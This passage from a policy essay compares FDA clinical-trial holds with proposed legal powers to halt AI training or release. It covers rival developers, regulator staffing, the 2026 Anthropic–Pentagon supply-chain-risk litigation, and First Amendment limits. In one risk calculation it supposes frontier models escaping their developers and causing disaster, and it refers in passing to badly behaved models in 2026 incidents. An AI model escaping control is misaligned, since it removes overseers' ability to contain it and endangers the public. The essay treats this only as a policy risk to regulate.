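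It may also be unclear which activity to stop. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI law, in force or in draft, was based on the assumption that models improve mainly through ever larger initial training runs, which recent events had already undermined. If more new abilities come from later training and from the software around a model, it is harder to say what an order should cover, much as Carpenter and Ezell found it hard to define the product.

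The comparison favours AI in one respect, though. Halting the TGN1412 trial couldn't help the six men who had already received the antibody, whereas switching off the chips stops a model at once if every copy is on them. So an early order could work better on a training run than on a drug trial. **Law could repair this condition before release**, with rules on containment and a power that covers training and internal use. **It could not repair it once the weights are public.**

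### Rivals who carry on

When the FDA halts a trial, the patients in it are safer no matter what other drug companies do. Halting one company's AI training protects people in this way only for some dangers.

Suppose two developers each have a model with a 5% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. Stopping one developer lowers it to 5%, so the order removes nearly half the risk even though the other developer ignores it.

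Suppose the danger is that a model will help terrorists make a weapon, and a rival is about to release an equally helpful one. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips and a possible loss of $10 billion, a 45-day halt was worth its cost if the chance of harm exceeded about 4%. If there is an even chance that the rival's model would lead to the same harm anyway, the halt prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 8%. If that chance is 90%, the threshold is about 40%.

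So "our rivals will do it anyway" is a good objection to only some stops. It is a poor one when the problem is one company's badly behaved model, as it was in most of the 2026 incidents.

Officials can deal with rivals at home by stopping them too. In 2010 the FDA halted trials of a whole class of experimental painkillers that block nerve growth factor, after some patients' joints had deteriorated badly. The biotech company Regeneron had to stop because of a case in another company's trial. The FDA could do this because it sees every sponsor's confidential safety reports. An AI regulator with similar access could tell all developers to check for a fault found at one of them, and stop those that had it. **At home, law could repair this condition.**

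No American official can order a foreign developer to stop. The FDA can't stop a trial in another country either, but a company that hopes to sell the drug in America has to satisfy the agency in the end. The same pressure might work on a foreign AI company that wants American customers. It wouldn't work on a government that is training models for its own army. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* therefore pairs its rules for companies with international institutions modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. **Congress could not repair this part alone.**

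How much that matters depends on the length of the stop. If an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, a 45-day halt uses up about a quarter of the lead. That is a serious loss, but a model that escapes from an American laboratory also endangers Americans, whichever country is ahead.

### Expertise

The FDA's reviewers have seen thousands of applications, and the agency already regulates AI medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates this oversight as the most accountable of the systems it compares. But most of these devices are narrow systems with fixed algorithms that reviewers can still assess. As of April, the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI, which produces text or images. This suggests that even a strong regulator may lack the tools to evaluate generative AI.

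An AI regulator would also have to hire from the same small group of people as the developers, who pay far more than governments usually do. Congress could solve this by funding higher salaries. Two hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about as much as 14 days of idle chips in the 100,000-chip example. Developers could cover this through fees, as drug companies do when they pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a full application. High salaries wouldn't stop staff from going easy on a company they hoped to join later, so the agency would also need rules to address that.

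Experience with halting AI training would take longer to build up. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to block an unsafe drug. Congress did not extend this to 180 days, or require trials to show that drugs worked, until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of AI regulation, identifies slow rulemaking as the largest obstacle to an approval system for AI, because agencies work on much longer timescales than developers. Legislation could fix this, but perhaps not quickly enough. In the meantime, a regulator could borrow expertise. Fairly small teams at Britain's AI Security Institute and METR have made important findings about frontier models.

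### People who never agreed to the risk

People in a drug trial sign a consent form and can leave whenever they like. Workers don't consent in the same way, but they know where they work, can see many of the hazards and can complain. If an AI model causes a catastrophe, many of the victims may never have used it or heard of its developer.

Drug trial volunteers accept the risk, whereas people whom AI may put at risk were never asked. If a regulator may protect volunteers anyway, it has at least as good a reason to protect people who did not consent, so this difference does not justify giving officials less power over AI.

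Drug law addresses a similar problem when researchers test emergency treatments on patients who are unconscious and can't consent. The FDA allows these trials only if the researchers also consult the community where the trial will take place, publicly disclose the plans and risks beforehand, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. An AI law could likewise require developers to publish their plans and have an outside body monitor any training run that might endanger the public.

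The more practical problem is that no one is well placed to complain. American miners and factory workers can legally challenge an official who does too little. Members of the public usually don't know what a developer is training, and would struggle to persuade a court that the danger affected them in particular. The law could not obtain everyone's consent, but it could provide a complainant by giving an independent public advocate access to the evidence and the right to request a stop.

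### Turning the power on a disfavoured firm

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department was mainly about who could buy Anthropic's models, not about a stop order, and the company could keep training them. But it is the best evidence so far of how officials might use a security power against an AI developer that had angered them.

Anthropic's terms barred the Department of War from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree or be labelled a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential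 to national security.

Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two laws.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of the designations. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Their main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which it cannot do once the department has deployed a model. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have cleared this up if asked beforehand, and that the government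 had shown no urgent reason not to ask.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The two courts applied different statutes, but they also differed in how much they trusted the Secretary.

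Part of the disagreement had already come up at the hearing in May, when Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every frontier model, and Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. If opacity is enough evidence of danger, an official can use it to justify acting against whichever developer he dislikes.

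A power to stop a model because information is missing could fail in the same way, since no developer can fully explain how its model works. So the list of required information should be the same for every developer, and an official who stops one should have to explain why others missing the same information may continue.

The government's position is partly reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But he agreed with her that citing national security shouldn't end a court's review. And according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the department could have stopped buying Claude through ordinary procurement channels, without calling Anthropic a security risk.

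Anthropic's experience in Washington is discouraging for any developer that expects quick protection from the courts. The company sued on 9 March, and on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

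In October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" and excused his failure to give the required notice because of one sentence about urgency. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The result matters for the AI bills because cases under two of them would go to the same court.

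Politics can affect drug regulation too. In 2011 the head of the FDA concluded that girls under 17 could safely buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, the Cabinet member above her, overruled her. In 2013 a federal judge called Sebelius's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. Clinical holds probably stay out of politics partly because the division directors who order them are several levels below the Cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official acting would be the Secretary, a Cabinet member.

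Officials can also misuse a stop power by sparing a friend. An AI law could guard against both abuses by combining a duty to act, like the mine inspector's, with a decision by specialists, written reasons and early review by a judge. But law could only partly fix this weakness. Even the FRONTIER Act's exclusive-route clause wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the officials said they feared unreliable military systems rather than a catastrophe.

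### Free speech

Anthropic won in California partly because the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from punishing its critics. Groups as different as the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, had signed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting the company. Anthropic's claim concerned its leaders' public statements. A developer under a stop order might make the broader claim that building or releasing a model is itself speech.

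Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people don't use them to exchange ideas. They think it probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. Their main precedent is a case from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without getting an export licence. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the law is still unsettled.

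On this view, an order to end a computation or lock away a checkpoint is fairly safe from legal challenge. An order against release is less safe, because text that people write with a model is probably their own protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system of government approval for releases as an administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has enough procedural safeguards.

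The Supreme Court set out such safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor has to go to court promptly and prove its case, and any ban before the ruling must be brief. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer has to sue, and usually has to wait for a final order before suing.

The government would answer that these rules don't apply because it is stopping a machine for what it does, regardless of what anyone is saying. That is convincing if the model is breaking into computers, but less convincing if the danger is that the model explains how to make a weapon, because that danger lies in the words.

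An order that stopped researchers from publishing a new algorithm would be the hardest to defend. Mark and Scher think courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A law could solve most of the free-speech problem by confining stop orders to training, running and releasing models, and by involving a judge early. If Congress keeps the FRONTIER Act's delay, a free-speech challenge to the statute itself would be one of the few claims a developer could take to court immediately.
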